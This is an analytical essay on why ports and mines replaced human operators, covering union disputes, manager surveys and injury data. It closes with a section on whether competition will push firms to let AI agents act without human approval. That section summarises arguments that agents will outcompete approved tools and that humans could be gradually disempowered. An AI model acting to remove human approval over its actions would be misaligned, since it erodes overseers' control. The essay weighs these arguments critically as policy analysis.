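In 1998 Patrick, one of the two companies that dominated Australian container handling, dismissed its unionised workforce and tried to replace it with non-union labour. The courts ruled the restructuring illegal, and members of the Maritime Union of Australia went back to work. In 2005 Patrick began using driverless straddle carriers in Brisbane.

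In July 2012 Patrick announced its next conversion, which would cut 270 of the 511 jobs at Port Botany in Sydney and bring in driverless carriers there too. Only two months earlier, it had settled another dispute, which had lasted 20 months and involved about 1,200 dockworkers, according to the Sydney Morning Herald's *Patrick Risks War On Waterfront As 270 Axed At Botany* (2012). The company planned to invest A$348 million and expected to save A$50 million a year.

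These numbers are close to the equal-cost case. At a 15 per cent capital charge, A$348 million costs about A$52 million a year, slightly more than the A$50 million saving. But part of the money went into developing more of the site, so the automation alone probably paid for itself. If the saving came entirely from the 270 jobs, each job had cost Patrick about A$185,000 a year.

The Maritime Union of Australia said the real motive was power. In its *1998 all over again at Patrick's Port Botany* (2012), deputy national secretary Mick Doleman called the decision "about ideology, not productivity". He pointed out that the target container rates in Brisbane's labour agreement were lower than elsewhere in the country. He also said Patrick had explicitly guaranteed during the pay talks that every straddle carrier would have a driver.

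John Mullen, chief executive of Patrick's parent company, called the investment a "vote of confidence" in the business and said driverless carriers were the future of the industry. A new competitor, Hutchison, planned to use them in Australia too. But Mullen had also said he wanted to change the work culture at Port Botany, where he claimed abuse of the system was "endemic in the DNA". That suggests he wanted more control over the work as well as a smaller wage bill.

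Patrick's managers later described a productivity gain too. Each carrier served one fixed point before the conversion, but the new system sends any free carrier to the next job, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Sydney’s automated shipping terminal*. As with haul trucks, some of the gain may come from better dispatching.

Patrick had already used the technology in Brisbane for seven years before the 2012 announcement, and a project this size takes more than two months to plan, so the announcement was probably not revenge for the dispute. The dispute could still have strengthened the case for the project.

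The dockworkers' union could keep a pay dispute going for 20 months, but it couldn't stop the conversion. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF 2012) declared that "this plan will be defeated", and Australian union leader Paddy Crumlin threatened action at overseas ports against ships bound for Port Botany, according to the Maritime Union of Australia's *Threat of new waterfront war over automation on wharves*. MarineLink's *Port Botany Terminal News* reported that the terminal was running 45 driverless carriers by July 2015.

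The same union is now fighting DP World's plan to use driverless trucks at its four Australian container terminals. The union says up to a thousand jobs could be lost, about 60 per cent of the company's dockworkers (The Maritime Executive, *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*). It can't legally strike until its contract expires in 2028. Instead, it has launched a national advertising campaign and is asking for a 28-hour week at full pay for members whose jobs are at risk, which would give them some of the savings from automation as free time.

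CICTAR, a pro-union research group, wrote a report with the union describing the plan as a transfer of income from workers to the company. CICTAR expects DP World to charge customers the same while paying fewer workers. It also found that wages had already fallen since 2019 from about half of the company's Australian revenue to about a third, as the company raised its charges. If so, the company increased its share of revenue without the new trucks. Removing 60 per cent of the labour would now save at most about a fifth of revenue, compared with 30 per cent when wages took half.

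### Two American coasts, two kinds of contract

Dockworkers on the American west coast traded away much of their power to block machines. In 1960 their union, the ILWU, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers introduce machines and drop work rules that required unnecessary labour. In return, employers put $29 million into a fund for early retirement and earnings guarantees, and promised that no registered dockworker would be laid off because of the new methods. In its 2008 contract, the ILWU accepted fully automated terminals in exchange for the work of maintaining the new equipment. The current contract raised pay by 32 per cent and runs until July 2028.

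Few terminals on the west coast are automated, although employers there have well-paid workers, face a union that can close every port on the coast, and have been allowed to automate since 2008. This suggests that bargaining power is not a strong enough motive by itself. The high cost of converting a terminal probably explains much of this. The maintenance clause also reduces the savings from automation, because the company replaces some of its operators with mechanics from the same union.

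The ILWU could also delay automation without a contractual veto. In 2019 a Maersk subsidiary wanted to introduce driverless carriers at Pier 400 in Los Angeles. Dockworkers spent months fighting the construction permit at the harbour commission and the city council, and the dispute ended with an agreement to retrain union members.

On the east and Gulf coasts, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), has kept more of its veto. Its members closed 36 ports for three days in October 2024, the first such shutdown of container traffic since the 1970s (Rojas, 2026, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*). The strike ended with a 62 per cent pay rise, an average of 8.4 per cent a year, but the two sides did not settle the dispute over automation until January 2025.

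The January deal reportedly kept the existing rules on automation for another six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025). Those rules let employers introduce some automated equipment if they also provide paid jobs to go with it. Rojas describes the contract as banning only cranes that need no workers, so it still allows semi-automated yards like the one in Bayonne.

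In the break-even condition, the pay rise increases w, which makes automation more profitable, while the job requirement increases s, the share of labour that the company has to keep, which makes it less profitable. If a terminal could automate and keep only 30 per cent of the labour, a 62 per cent pay rise would make the labour saving 62 per cent bigger. But if the contract forced it to keep 57 per cent, the saving would be the same as before the rise (1.62 × 0.43 ≈ 0.70). A strong union can therefore win a large raise without making automation more profitable, provided it also secures enough required jobs. Labour savings at American terminals have generally been smaller than expected, and jobs kept under contracts like these are one likely reason.

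Some rents would survive automation because nobody has to operate a machine to receive them. For example, the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor estimated in its 2019–20 report that more than 590 people were receiving over $147 million a year in outsized salaries, or about $250,000 each, partly for hours when they didn't have to be at the port. The industry's labour agreement didn't require these payments.

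Unions can also get politicians to partly block automation. Congress has restricted a federal grant programme for zero-emission port equipment to machines that people operate or maintain, according to the Congressional Research Service. A terminal can still automate, but it can't use these grants for machines that don't qualify.

### Rotterdam after automation

Rotterdam's unions negotiated over the consequences of automation but did not prevent it. In 2015, two highly automated terminals opened on the Maasvlakte, the port's extension into the North Sea. Dockworkers feared that they would take work from older terminals, and held a 24-hour strike in January 2016. Later that year, employers agreed to avoid compulsory redundancies in the container sector until July 2020.

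A guarantee like this delays the labour saving, but once it ends, the company gets the full saving every year. If a terminal no longer needs 100 workers who each cost €80,000 a year, and it guarantees their jobs for four years, it could give up €32 million, or less if some of them retire or take other jobs in the port. Whether the delay prevents an investment depends on how long the equipment will last. A four-year delay matters much less for a terminal built to run for 25 years than for one that will replace its vehicles after ten.

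Dockworkers also kept their power to stop the port after operators were removed. In October 2025 a strike by lashers, who secure containers on ships, disrupted container handling in Rotterdam for several days. Even the automated terminals need lashers. Like the watchmen in Los Angeles and Long Beach, they are a small part of the workforce, but very little cargo can move without them.

### Unions and driverless trucks

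Iron-ore miners in the Pilbara once had some of Australia's strongest unions. The unions' decline began with a bitter dispute at the Robe River mine in 1986. Rio Tinto's iron-ore business moved most of its workers to individual contracts in the early 1990s, and BHP began offering such contracts in 1999. When Rio Tinto started testing driverless trucks in 2008, its drivers were well paid but had little power to strike and no veto over the trucks.

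Much of that pay wasn't rent by Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition, because it compensated drivers for heat, 12-hour shifts and weeks away from home. Suppose a driver earns A$150,000 and wouldn't take the job for less than A$140,000. The rent is only A$10,000, even if the same person could earn A$90,000 in Perth. The other A$50,000 of the difference between the two salaries is what it costs to get someone to live in a camp. A machine that removes the need for camp life saves that cost for society as well as for the company.

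A shortage can push pay above this minimum. Here the excess counts as rent, even if no union won it. Unlike a wage set by a union, it tends to disappear when more drivers become available, as they did at Maules Creek. In the Pilbara, then, bargaining power came mainly from scarce labour, and it explains little that labour cost and remoteness don't already explain. Companies may also have wanted to keep unions from returning, but that motive is hard to test.

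Unions were much stronger in Chilean copper mining. In 2017 workers at Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, went on strike for about six weeks. Yet driverless trucks spread slowly in Chile after an early start at Gabriela Mistral, a new mine where the company didn't have to dismiss any drivers. If the threat of strikes were the main reason to automate, Chile should have moved faster than Australia. Unions at older mines may have discouraged automation, or Chilean companies may have been waiting for cheaper equipment.

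Canada's oil sands offer better evidence that high union pay can motivate automation. Alister Cowan, chief financial officer of the oil company Suncor, told investors in 2017 that driverless trucks would take 800 people off its site, at an average of C$200,000 each. That comes to C$160 million a year. Suncor announced in 2018 that it would introduce more than 150 driverless trucks over six years. Unifor, the workers' union, objected to the job losses but didn't stop the project.

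Suncor's figure is close to the A$200,000 assumed earlier for a driver in the Pilbara, where unions were weak. The comparison is rough, since Suncor's figure is an average given by an executive and the Pilbara figure is an assumption. But both places are remote and had trouble recruiting during mining booms. That may explain much of the high pay at Suncor too, even though a union negotiated it.

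## Predictability and safety as reasons to remove operators

Managers of automated container terminals rank safety first among their reasons for automating, and they rank steadier performance about level with lower labour cost. There is fairly good evidence that driverless trucks injure fewer people at mines, but much less evidence about injuries at ports. Steadier performance is valuable even when a machine is no faster, though at a busy site it makes up for only a small loss of speed. Safety was probably a real motive too, but it rarely seems to have been enough to get surface mines and ports to automate without a financial case.

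### What 32 terminal managers said

Between February and July 2021, Knatz and colleagues surveyed the companies that ran the world's 62 automated container terminals and received usable replies for 32, of which 11 were fully automated and 21 semi-automated. Respondents, usually the chief executive, chief operating officer or managing director, scored 14 possible reasons for automating from 0 (not a factor) to 7 (maximum importance). They then used the same scale to score the benefits the terminal had seen.

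| Possible reason | Importance | Benefit realised | Terminals scoring its importance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6.28 | 6.28 | 18 |
| Lower unit cost | 5.94 | 5.63 | 14 |
| Less variable performance | 5.62 | 5.47 | 12 |
| Lower labour cost | 5.37 | 5.44 | 13 |
| Round-the-clock work | 5.16 | 4.88 | 10 |
| Freedom from illness, labour disputes and the like | 5.06 | 5.59 | 5 |
| Handling larger ships | 4.97 | 4.72 | 7 |
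| Lower emissions | 4.94 | 5.38 | 6 |
| Faster truck visits | 4.66 | 5.03 | 4 |
| Meeting shipping lines' performance targets | 3.84 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Limited land | 3.63 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Testing or showcasing technology | 3.19 | 4.34 | 3 |
| Competition from automated rivals | 2.50 | not asked | 1 |
| Public subsidies | 1.72 | not asked | 2 |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. With 32 replies, safety's lead of 0.34 over unit cost is not much larger than its standard error, and steadier performance leads labour cost by even less. Safety's lead of 0.91 over labour cost is about three times its standard error, so safety probably does rank above labour cost.

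The survey covered three of the four proposed drivers: labour cost, predictability and bargaining power, which it combined with illness. It had no question about remoteness, which matters little at ports, or about faster cranes. The questions closest to faster cranes were about round-the-clock work and handling larger ships, and both scored a little lower than labour cost. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether managers cared more about labour cost than about faster cranes.

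The order also differs by region. In Knatz and colleagues' longer report, safety ranked first in the United States and Europe, while unit cost ranked first in Pacific Asia. At the six Chinese terminals, steadier performance scored highest, at 6.50, compared with 5.00 at the six American ones. Chinese managers also scored labour cost a full point higher than American managers did. American dockworkers earn far more, but their union contracts can limit the savings from automation. With only six terminals in each group, one unusual reply could change these averages a lot, but they suggest that Chinese terminals had reasons to automate even when wages were low.

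### Did the terminals get what they wanted?

Managers mostly got the benefits they expected from removing operators. Safety scored 6.28 both as a reason for removing them and as a benefit. Steadiness fell slightly short of expectations. The largest shortfall was in unit cost, where 38 per cent of managers had overestimated the benefit.

Labour savings met expectations on average, but results varied by region. In Pacific Asia, their score rose from 5.75 as a reason to automate to 6.08 as a benefit, while in Europe it fell from 5.60 to 5.30. American terminals had the lowest initial score and the largest drop, from 4.67 to 4.17. None of the six American terminals did better than expected on labour cost, and two did worse. Knatz and colleagues think the likely cause is labour contracts that guarantee wages for displaced workers. European managers were more disappointed by round-the-clock work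 than by labour savings, with its score falling from 6.30 to 4.80.

These comparisons are rough, because a reason's importance can differ from the size of the expected benefit. A manager might give safety a 7 because even one death is intolerable, without expecting injuries to fall much. Similarly, the score for testing technology rose from 3.19 to 4.34, but this may only mean that managers hadn't cared much about it beforehand.

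### How far to trust the ranking

The managers were recalling decisions some had made many years earlier. Knatz and colleagues often had to track down people who had since retired or moved to another terminal. Someone who knows how a project turned out may remember its good results as its original purpose, which could be why so many scores for reasons and benefits match.

The pandemic probably affected the answers too. Managers filled in the survey after Covid had kept dockworkers at home around the world, and they scored freedom from illness and disputes half a point higher as a benefit of automation than as a reason for it. Because the question combined illness with disputes, it is a poor measure of bargaining power. Even so, managers at fully automated terminals scored it only 4.00 as a reason, compared with 5.62 at semi-automated ones, the only statistically significant difference between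 the two groups. If companies had removed more operators mainly to escape disputes, managers at the fully automated terminals should have given it the higher score.

Managers may also have rated safety highly because it is a respectable reason to give, unlike cutting jobs. The survey was confidential, which should have made them more candid, but some companies put their answers through lengthy internal reviews before returning them. But 13 managers gave labour cost a 7, so they weren't hiding it. The wish to sound respectable could easily explain safety's narrow lead over unit cost, though it is less likely to explain why all but one manager gave safety at least a 5.

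None of Australia's six automated terminals replied, so the survey leaves out Patrick, whose dispute with its union is the best-documented case of bargaining power. It also leaves out every terminal that considered automation and rejected it. This is the more serious gap, because managers of manned terminals might value safety just as highly. If they do, safety can't explain why some terminals automated and others didn't.

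GAO's *Port Technology* partly fills the gap because it includes American companies that kept their operators. GAO groups the considerations behind their decisions into labour, cost, company priorities and terminal operations. Safety isn't a separate category, although some people GAO interviewed said automation made ports safer.

### What steadiness is worth

Suppose that, on average, a yard crane takes 2.5 minutes per container and a vehicle arrives every 2.94 minutes, so the crane is busy 85 per cent of the time. If neither time ever varied, no vehicle would wait. Queues form because some jobs run long and some vehicles arrive close together.

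The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in 1961:

wait ≈ [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(a² + s²) ÷ 2] × t

Here t is the average job time and u is the load, the share of time the machine is busy. The variation in the gaps between arrivals is a, and the variation in job times is s. Both a and s are standard deviations divided by the corresponding average, so 0 means perfectly regular.

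For a manned crane with a = 1 and s = 0.8, the wait is 5.67 × 0.82 × 2.5, or about 11.6 minutes. The table compares this with the waits for much steadier unmanned cranes. All the values are assumptions, and the same number of vehicles arrives in every row.

| Crane | Average job | Load | Variation in job times | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manned | 2.5 min | 85% | 0.8 | 11.6 min |
| Unmanned, same speed | 2.5 min | 85% | 0.3 | 7.7 min |
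| Unmanned, jobs take 5% longer | 2.625 min | 89.25% | 0.3 | 11.9 min |
| Unmanned, jobs take 10% longer | 2.75 min | 93.5% | 0.3 | 21.6 min |

All four cranes move the same number of containers per day. At the same speed, the steadier crane cuts the wait by a third without raising output, which is the kind of benefit that would support the claim about predictability. But the benefit disappears when jobs take just under 5 per cent longer, and at 10 per cent the wait nearly doubles. If automated terminals really are 7 to 15 per cent less productive, as McKinsey's respondents reported, steadiness at a single machine this busy wouldn't make up for the loss.

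When a crane is less busy, its jobs can take longer without increasing the wait. At 60 per cent load, they could take about 11 per cent longer, but the manned crane's wait at that load is only about three minutes, so there is little to gain.

Steadiness is worth more if it spreads along the chain, because one machine's finished jobs are the next machine's arrivals. If the variation in arrivals also fell from 1 to 0.5, the wait at the crane that is 10 per cent slower would be only 6.7 minutes. A fully automated terminal should therefore benefit more than a semi-automated one. The managers' scores support this only slightly, with realised steadiness rated 5.64 at fully automated terminals and 5.38 at semi-automated ones. Ships and road trucks still arrive irregularly at both kinds of terminal.

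Steadiness also depends on how often a machine gets stuck. Knatz and colleagues cite research showing that automated terminals have trouble with open-top containers and unusual weights, which usually require someone to step in. Suppose one job in every hundred takes the same-speed unmanned crane 20 minutes instead of 2.5. The average job then takes 7 per cent longer, and the variation in job times rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The average wait rises to about 20 minutes, much longer than with the manned crane, even though 99 jobs in 100 are steadier.

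Shipping lines have good reason to want predictable terminals, because a late departure can make a ship miss its slot at the next port. Managers who gave more weight to the lines' performance targets also tended to give more weight to steadiness. But the targets scored only 3.84, so pressure from the lines doesn't explain most of the managers' interest in steadiness.

### Many small absences or one large failure

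Replacing drivers with a central system can make daily output less predictable, even if each truck drives more consistently. Suppose a mine has 25 trucks and each driver has a 4 per cent chance of being absent on a given day. The mine loses one truck a day on average, with a standard deviation of about one. If the trucks are driverless and depend on a network with a 4 per cent chance of failing for the day, the average loss is still one truck a day. But the mine loses all 25 trucks on one day in 25 and none on the other days, so the standard deviation rises to about five.

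Real networks should fail much less often than that, and usually for less than a day. The example shows only that a fleet of driverless trucks can stop all at once, whereas drivers rarely all fall ill together, although they can all go on strike.

Automating trucks hasn't freed mining companies from staff shortages altogether, because they have had trouble recruiting and keeping controllers. A controller quoted by the Sustainable Minerals Institute said that one person looked after 25 trucks on average. At that ratio, a controller's illness leaves 25 trucks short of a controller, while a driver's illness affects only one truck. The institute also cites research in several control rooms where controllers went up to six hours without a break, often because nobody could replace them.

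### Injuries at driverless mines

The most detailed evidence comes from one iron-ore mine in Western Australia while it was switching from manned to driverless trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) classified 998 truck incidents there between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. The paper doesn't name the mine, but *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies it as BHP's Jimblebar.

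In the best-known result, the mine's incident rate fell by 91 per cent, from 589 per million truck hours to 51. This figure is unreliable. Pascoe and colleagues give an average rate of 921 for the whole period, but the highest rate in any single year was 858. An average can't be higher than every year in it, so the yearly rates and the overall average must use different counts of hours.

They also report 968 incidents per million hours for manned trucks and 866 for driverless ones, only about a tenth fewer. But these incidents range from torn fuel hoses to collisions, and the types differ between the two fleets. In nearly a third of the driverless incidents, the system detected a possible collision with another machine. A driver who brakes in time probably doesn't file a report, so the manned rate may be too low. The driverless rate may also be too low, because the mine had recorded many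 driverless incidents as "financial" rather than safety events, and an ordinary search of its safety records would have missed them.

Injuries are a clearer test. Manned trucks were involved in 136 injuries to drivers, and driverless trucks in three injuries to technicians. Dividing the incident totals by the reported rates gives about 585,000 manned hours and 499,000 driverless hours, which works out to about 233 injuries per million hours for manned trucks and 6 for driverless ones. Even a large error in those hours wouldn't explain the gap. Many of the drivers' injuries were to the back, shoulder or neck, from sitting for long periods, driving on rough roads and being jolted as the excavator dropped rock into the tray. Removing the driver prevents those injuries regardless of how well the truck drives.

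Collisions seem to have fallen too, although the evidence comes from the companies. BHP told investors in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75 per cent fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the sites may differ in other ways, since most of the driverless ones are in Australia.

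Driverless trucks also create new dangers, mostly for people who work near them. Of the 53 incidents in Western Australia that the Sustainable Minerals Institute reviewed, 18 began when a manned vehicle got in the way of a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In one collision, described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the driver of a water cart didn't know where the truck was about to turn. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, couldn't stop in time, and the water cart driver had minor injuries.

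The network failure described earlier, which left two trucks to be recovered by hand, also nearly caused serious injury. The trucks drove forward as workers tried to climb aboard, according to WorkSafe WA. In a third case, a light vehicle drove through an intersection without stopping, less than ten metres from a driverless truck. The institute suspects that the driver trusted the truck to brake.

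Wet roads are another weakness of driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues linked 27 per cent of Jimblebar's driverless incidents to road conditions, mainly wet and slippery surfaces. Drivers could see the rain, slow down and warn each other, while the driverless trucks relied on traction control and on people lowering the speed limits. Most of the resulting slides endangered nobody, because the trucks had no one aboard and were usually far from manned vehicles.

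None of this evidence measures deaths, which are too rare to compare at a few mines. But driverless trucks have a large advantage on injuries, and its cause is obvious. That advantage is better supported than most of the productivity gains that the same companies report.

### Injuries at ports

Much less is known about ports. One terminal company told GAO that it had two or three injuries a month before it automated its yard cranes and none in the months since. Some of the past injuries were fatal. At the earlier rate, several months without an injury are unlikely to be due to chance. But this is one company's account, and it may not be typical.

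Knatz and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that full automation could reduce the injury rate by 40 per cent. They also cite an attempt to calculate the effect for the American west coast, which gave ambiguous results. UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found no clear evidence that automation was safer, either in the research or in the experience of terminal companies and labour representatives. People in the industry broadly agreed that automation could bring immediate risks for workers.

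Docks became much safer before automation. Sisson reports in *Automation and Safety in Container Terminals* that dockworkers on the American west coast had between three and four injuries per full-time worker per year before 1960. The rate fell sharply once containers replaced loose cargo. Automation therefore has fewer injuries left to prevent, and people still lash containers on board ship, which is one of the main sources of accidents.

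Some of the safety benefit also comes from employing fewer people. With about half as many people working at each quay crane, injuries there should fall by roughly half even if the remaining jobs are as dangerous as before. A terminal may therefore report fewer injuries because its work is safer or because it has fewer workers. Fewer people get hurt either way, but in the second case the safety benefit can't be separated from the labour saving.

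### Can safety be separated from disruption and labour cost?

The managers' scores don't separate safety from the other reasons for removing operators. Managers who rated safety highly also tended to give high ratings to steadiness (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match), freedom from illness and disputes (0.60), and labour cost (0.58). This may be because removing an operator affects all of these, or because some managers give high scores to everything.

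The correlations are also fragile. The published average and spread imply that 18 managers gave safety a 7, ten gave it a 6, three gave it a 5 and one gave it a 0. That 0 accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in the safety scores. If the same manager also gave low scores to labour cost and steadiness, one terminal could have produced much of the apparent link.

Comparing the savings is a better way to separate them. At Jimblebar's injury rates, a truck that works 6,400 hours a year would cause about 1.5 injuries a year with a driver and almost none without. If each injury cost the company A$100,000, which seems high given how many of the listed injuries are strains, going driverless would save about A$145,000 per truck per year. That is less than a quarter of the A$630,000 labour saving in the earlier example, and less than half of the A$325,000 yearly cost of automation. Avoiding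 injuries would therefore strengthen the financial case for automation but would not be enough on its own. This estimate leaves out deaths, which can close a mine and put its managers in court, and which managers presumably want to prevent regardless of the cost.

Companies also weigh safety against financial return. In 2022 BHP planned to make about 85 per cent of its ore haulage in Western Australia driverless within four years. The only exception was Yandi, a mine near the end of its life, according to the trade publication AMSJ. Yandi's drivers faced the same kinds of hazard as drivers elsewhere, but BHP had little time left to recover an investment there. BHP gave safety, production and cost as joint reasons for the programme, and safety alone evidently wasn't enough to justify automating Yandi.

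Ports can protect operators by moving them out of danger, which is cheaper than eliminating their jobs. One terminal company told GAO that its yard-crane operators now work together in a temperature-controlled office, away from dangerous equipment. Another moved its gate clerks indoors, where they no longer have to deal in person with nearly 5,000 trucks a day. A company that eliminates these jobs must also want something other than safety, such as lower labour cost or steadier operation.

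Safety is more convincing as the main reason for removing operators underground. On a longwall, where a machine shears coal from a long face, miners are exposed to explosions, noise and dust. Several Australian mines now routinely run these machines under remote supervision, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. The safety case is weak for draglines, the huge excavators used at some surface coal mines, and nobody is seriously trying to remove their operators. We would expect this pattern if danger drove automation, although dragline operators are also harder to replace because they need to be very skilled.

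At surface mines and ports, safety probably mattered most when the financial case was close. If Spalding was right that driverless trucks made no real difference to the value of an iron-ore mine, the prospect of fewer injuries could have been the deciding reason to adopt them.

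## Will competition force firms to let AI agents work without human approval?

If mines and ports are any guide, competition probably won't quickly force most firms to let AI agents work without human approval, but many firms may do it anyway. Some container terminals removed operators even where the new machines were no faster, and most terminals worldwide still have operators on their machines. The threat of losing business or closing because rivals had automated seems to have been a minor motive at ports. Managers of automated terminals scored competition from automated rivals at only 2.50 out of 7 as a reason to automate. Several well-known forecasts about AI agents give competition a much larger role.

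### Why approval might not last

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tool AIs with agent AIs. A tool AI works out the best action and reports it to a person, who decides what to do, while an agent AI makes the same calculation and then acts. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which ranks routes but lets the driver pick one.

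Gwern expects agents to outcompete AIs that need human approval, partly because the slowest step limits the speed of any process. If an AI works on a task for *a* hours and a person then takes *h* hours to approve the result, dropping the approval makes the task 1 + *h*/*a* times as fast.

| AI's working time | Time for approval | Speed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 times |
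| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 11 times |

The reviewer takes an hour in every row, so that hour becomes a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the firm's speed.

Waiting for human approval delays each task, but it need not reduce a firm's output per day. The firm can hire more reviewers to approve tasks in parallel, just as a mine can hire relief drivers, and keep its full output at the cost of their wages. Delay alone loses business only where a late result is worth much less, as in trading.

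Human reviewers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always behave like one by taking no action, but this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

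Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs only variation, copying and differences in success, and AI systems have all of these. If firms that hand more decisions to AI grow faster, autonomous AI will spread even if most managers would rather keep people involved.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage". Firms can copy an AI system far more cheaply than they can train an expert. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following minimum wage and safety rules, which have few equivalents for AI. These costs give firms a reason to switch even if AI does the work no better. And once people expect AI to take over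 a task, they have less reason to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. Their larger worry is that people could gradually and permanently lose their influence if that dependence ends.

More recent work also predicts that the human role will shrink. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by researchers at MIT, WashU and UCLA, predicts that machines will do most of the economy's work, and that people's control over it will depend on how much effort they put into monitoring and verifying AI agents (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 447*). Approval would then be one of the main jobs left for people, and so one of the main labour costs firms could still cut. Clark (2026, *Import AI 443*) reports a similar expectation from a workshop on automating AI research,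 that human involvement will add less and less as AI does more of the research.

### Proposals and doubts

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals in the world. It could also check an AI agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each built for a limited task. He argued that together these services could do what people want from a general agent, so nobody would need to build one.

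The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in the Gulf Times, prefers AI that advises people to AI that acts for them, and presents this as a choice for the technology industry. But one of his examples suggests why competing firms might not feel free to choose. A buyer's AI agent could refuse every price but the lowest, without the hesitation a person would feel. A firm with such an agent would get better deals than one that left the final decision to a person. If every firm used such an agent, negotiations would keep breaking down and everyone could end up worse off.

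Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think firms can keep control of AI without approving every action. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists other methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. They also expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. *AI normal technology* (2025) quotes an interview in which Narayanan said that a system's power also depends on where people deploy it, "and that environment is something that we control."

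Narayanan also expects adoption to be slow. On a slide in *AI Normal Technology*, he writes that it "happens at human speed" and notes that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Use has grown since those early figures, but they show that occasional use can spread much faster than reliance.

### The argument in four steps

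The case for competitive pressure combines several claims:

1. AI systems that act on their own outperform those that wait for human approval.
2. Firms adopt whatever performs better.
3. Firms that don't adopt it lose business to firms that do.
4. Human approval therefore disappears from most industries, and soon.

If autonomous systems perform better and firms adopt what performs better, the willing firms will switch. The unwilling ones will follow only if they risk losing business. A claim that this will happen soon needs separate evidence, because none of these three premises is about timing.

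### Did the machines have to perform better?

Many automated terminals haven't been more productive than conventional ones. APM Terminals, a Maersk subsidiary, used to run two terminals in Rotterdam, an older conventional one and a fully automated one on the newer Maasvlakte 2 site. Knatz and colleagues report that the company said the automated terminal was less productive than the conventional one. Yet in 2021 the company sold the conventional terminal to the port company Hutchison, and it planned to expand the automated one from 86 hectares to 180 by 2026.

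APM Terminals kept the automated terminal even though its machines were performing worse than those at the older one. The company blamed the terminal's small size and expected productivity to improve with more cargo, so it may have based its decision on future performance. It also had other reasons to prefer the newer site, which has 20 metres of water compared with 16.65 at the old one, according to *Determinants for Automation Levels in Port Containers Terminals at Antwerp and Rotterdam* (Harbi, 2021).

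Other terminals also missed their targets. TraPac in Los Angeles planned for 27 crane moves an hour but at first achieved 20. An anonymous manager told Knatz and colleagues that quay cranes take 20 to 30 per cent longer per cycle when operators run them from a control room instead of on board. That works out at 17 to 23 per cent fewer moves per hour.

Automation doesn't raise output per acre everywhere, although higher output per acre is the best evidence for it in California. By Harbi's figures, the manned deep-sea terminals in Rotterdam and Antwerp have a yearly capacity of about 34,000 TEU per hectare, compared with about 29,500 at the fully automated ones. Automated cranes stack containers more densely, but automated yards also need space for fences, vehicle lanes and transfer areas. The difference may not be real, because these are stated capacities, which depend on each terminal's assumptions.

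Mines fit the first step of the argument better. Driverless trucks probably move more rock in a year than manned ones, mainly because they run for more hours.

### Do firms adopt what performs better?

Competition will not reliably force firms to let AI agents work without human approval. Most haul trucks in Australia probably still have drivers, despite the gains Rio Tinto and Fortescue have reported. The terminal executives and other experts Harbi interviewed said the most important considerations were the total investment and the effect on operating costs. A faster machine helps only if the extra output is worth more than the machine costs.

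Competition can also discourage a firm from automating. One of Harbi's interviewees said that a working terminal that converts to automation must be willing to lose cargo to competitors during the change. PSA's Europa Terminal in Antwerp is staying open during its rebuild, so the work has to be done in three phases. The project should take ten years, according to Port of Antwerp-Bruges' *New cranes are a milestone in the transformation of Europa Terminal* (2026). PSA can cope more easily than most firms because its other terminals in the port can take some of the ships. A company with only one terminal and impatient customers might decide it can't afford the transition, even if it would be better off afterwards.

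### Do firms that keep people lose business?

More than 30 years after the first automated terminal opened, about nine in ten of the world's main container terminals still have no automated cargo handling. The way shipping lines choose ports helps explain how these terminals have survived. In 2017, the transport researcher Mary Brooks wrote on the site PortEconomics that the main considerations were the risks of a route, labour disputes, what competing lines offer, the lines' own investments in terminals, and whether a port has cranes big enough for the newest ships. She thought savings from automation might prompt a customer to reconsider a port but were unlikely to determine its choice.

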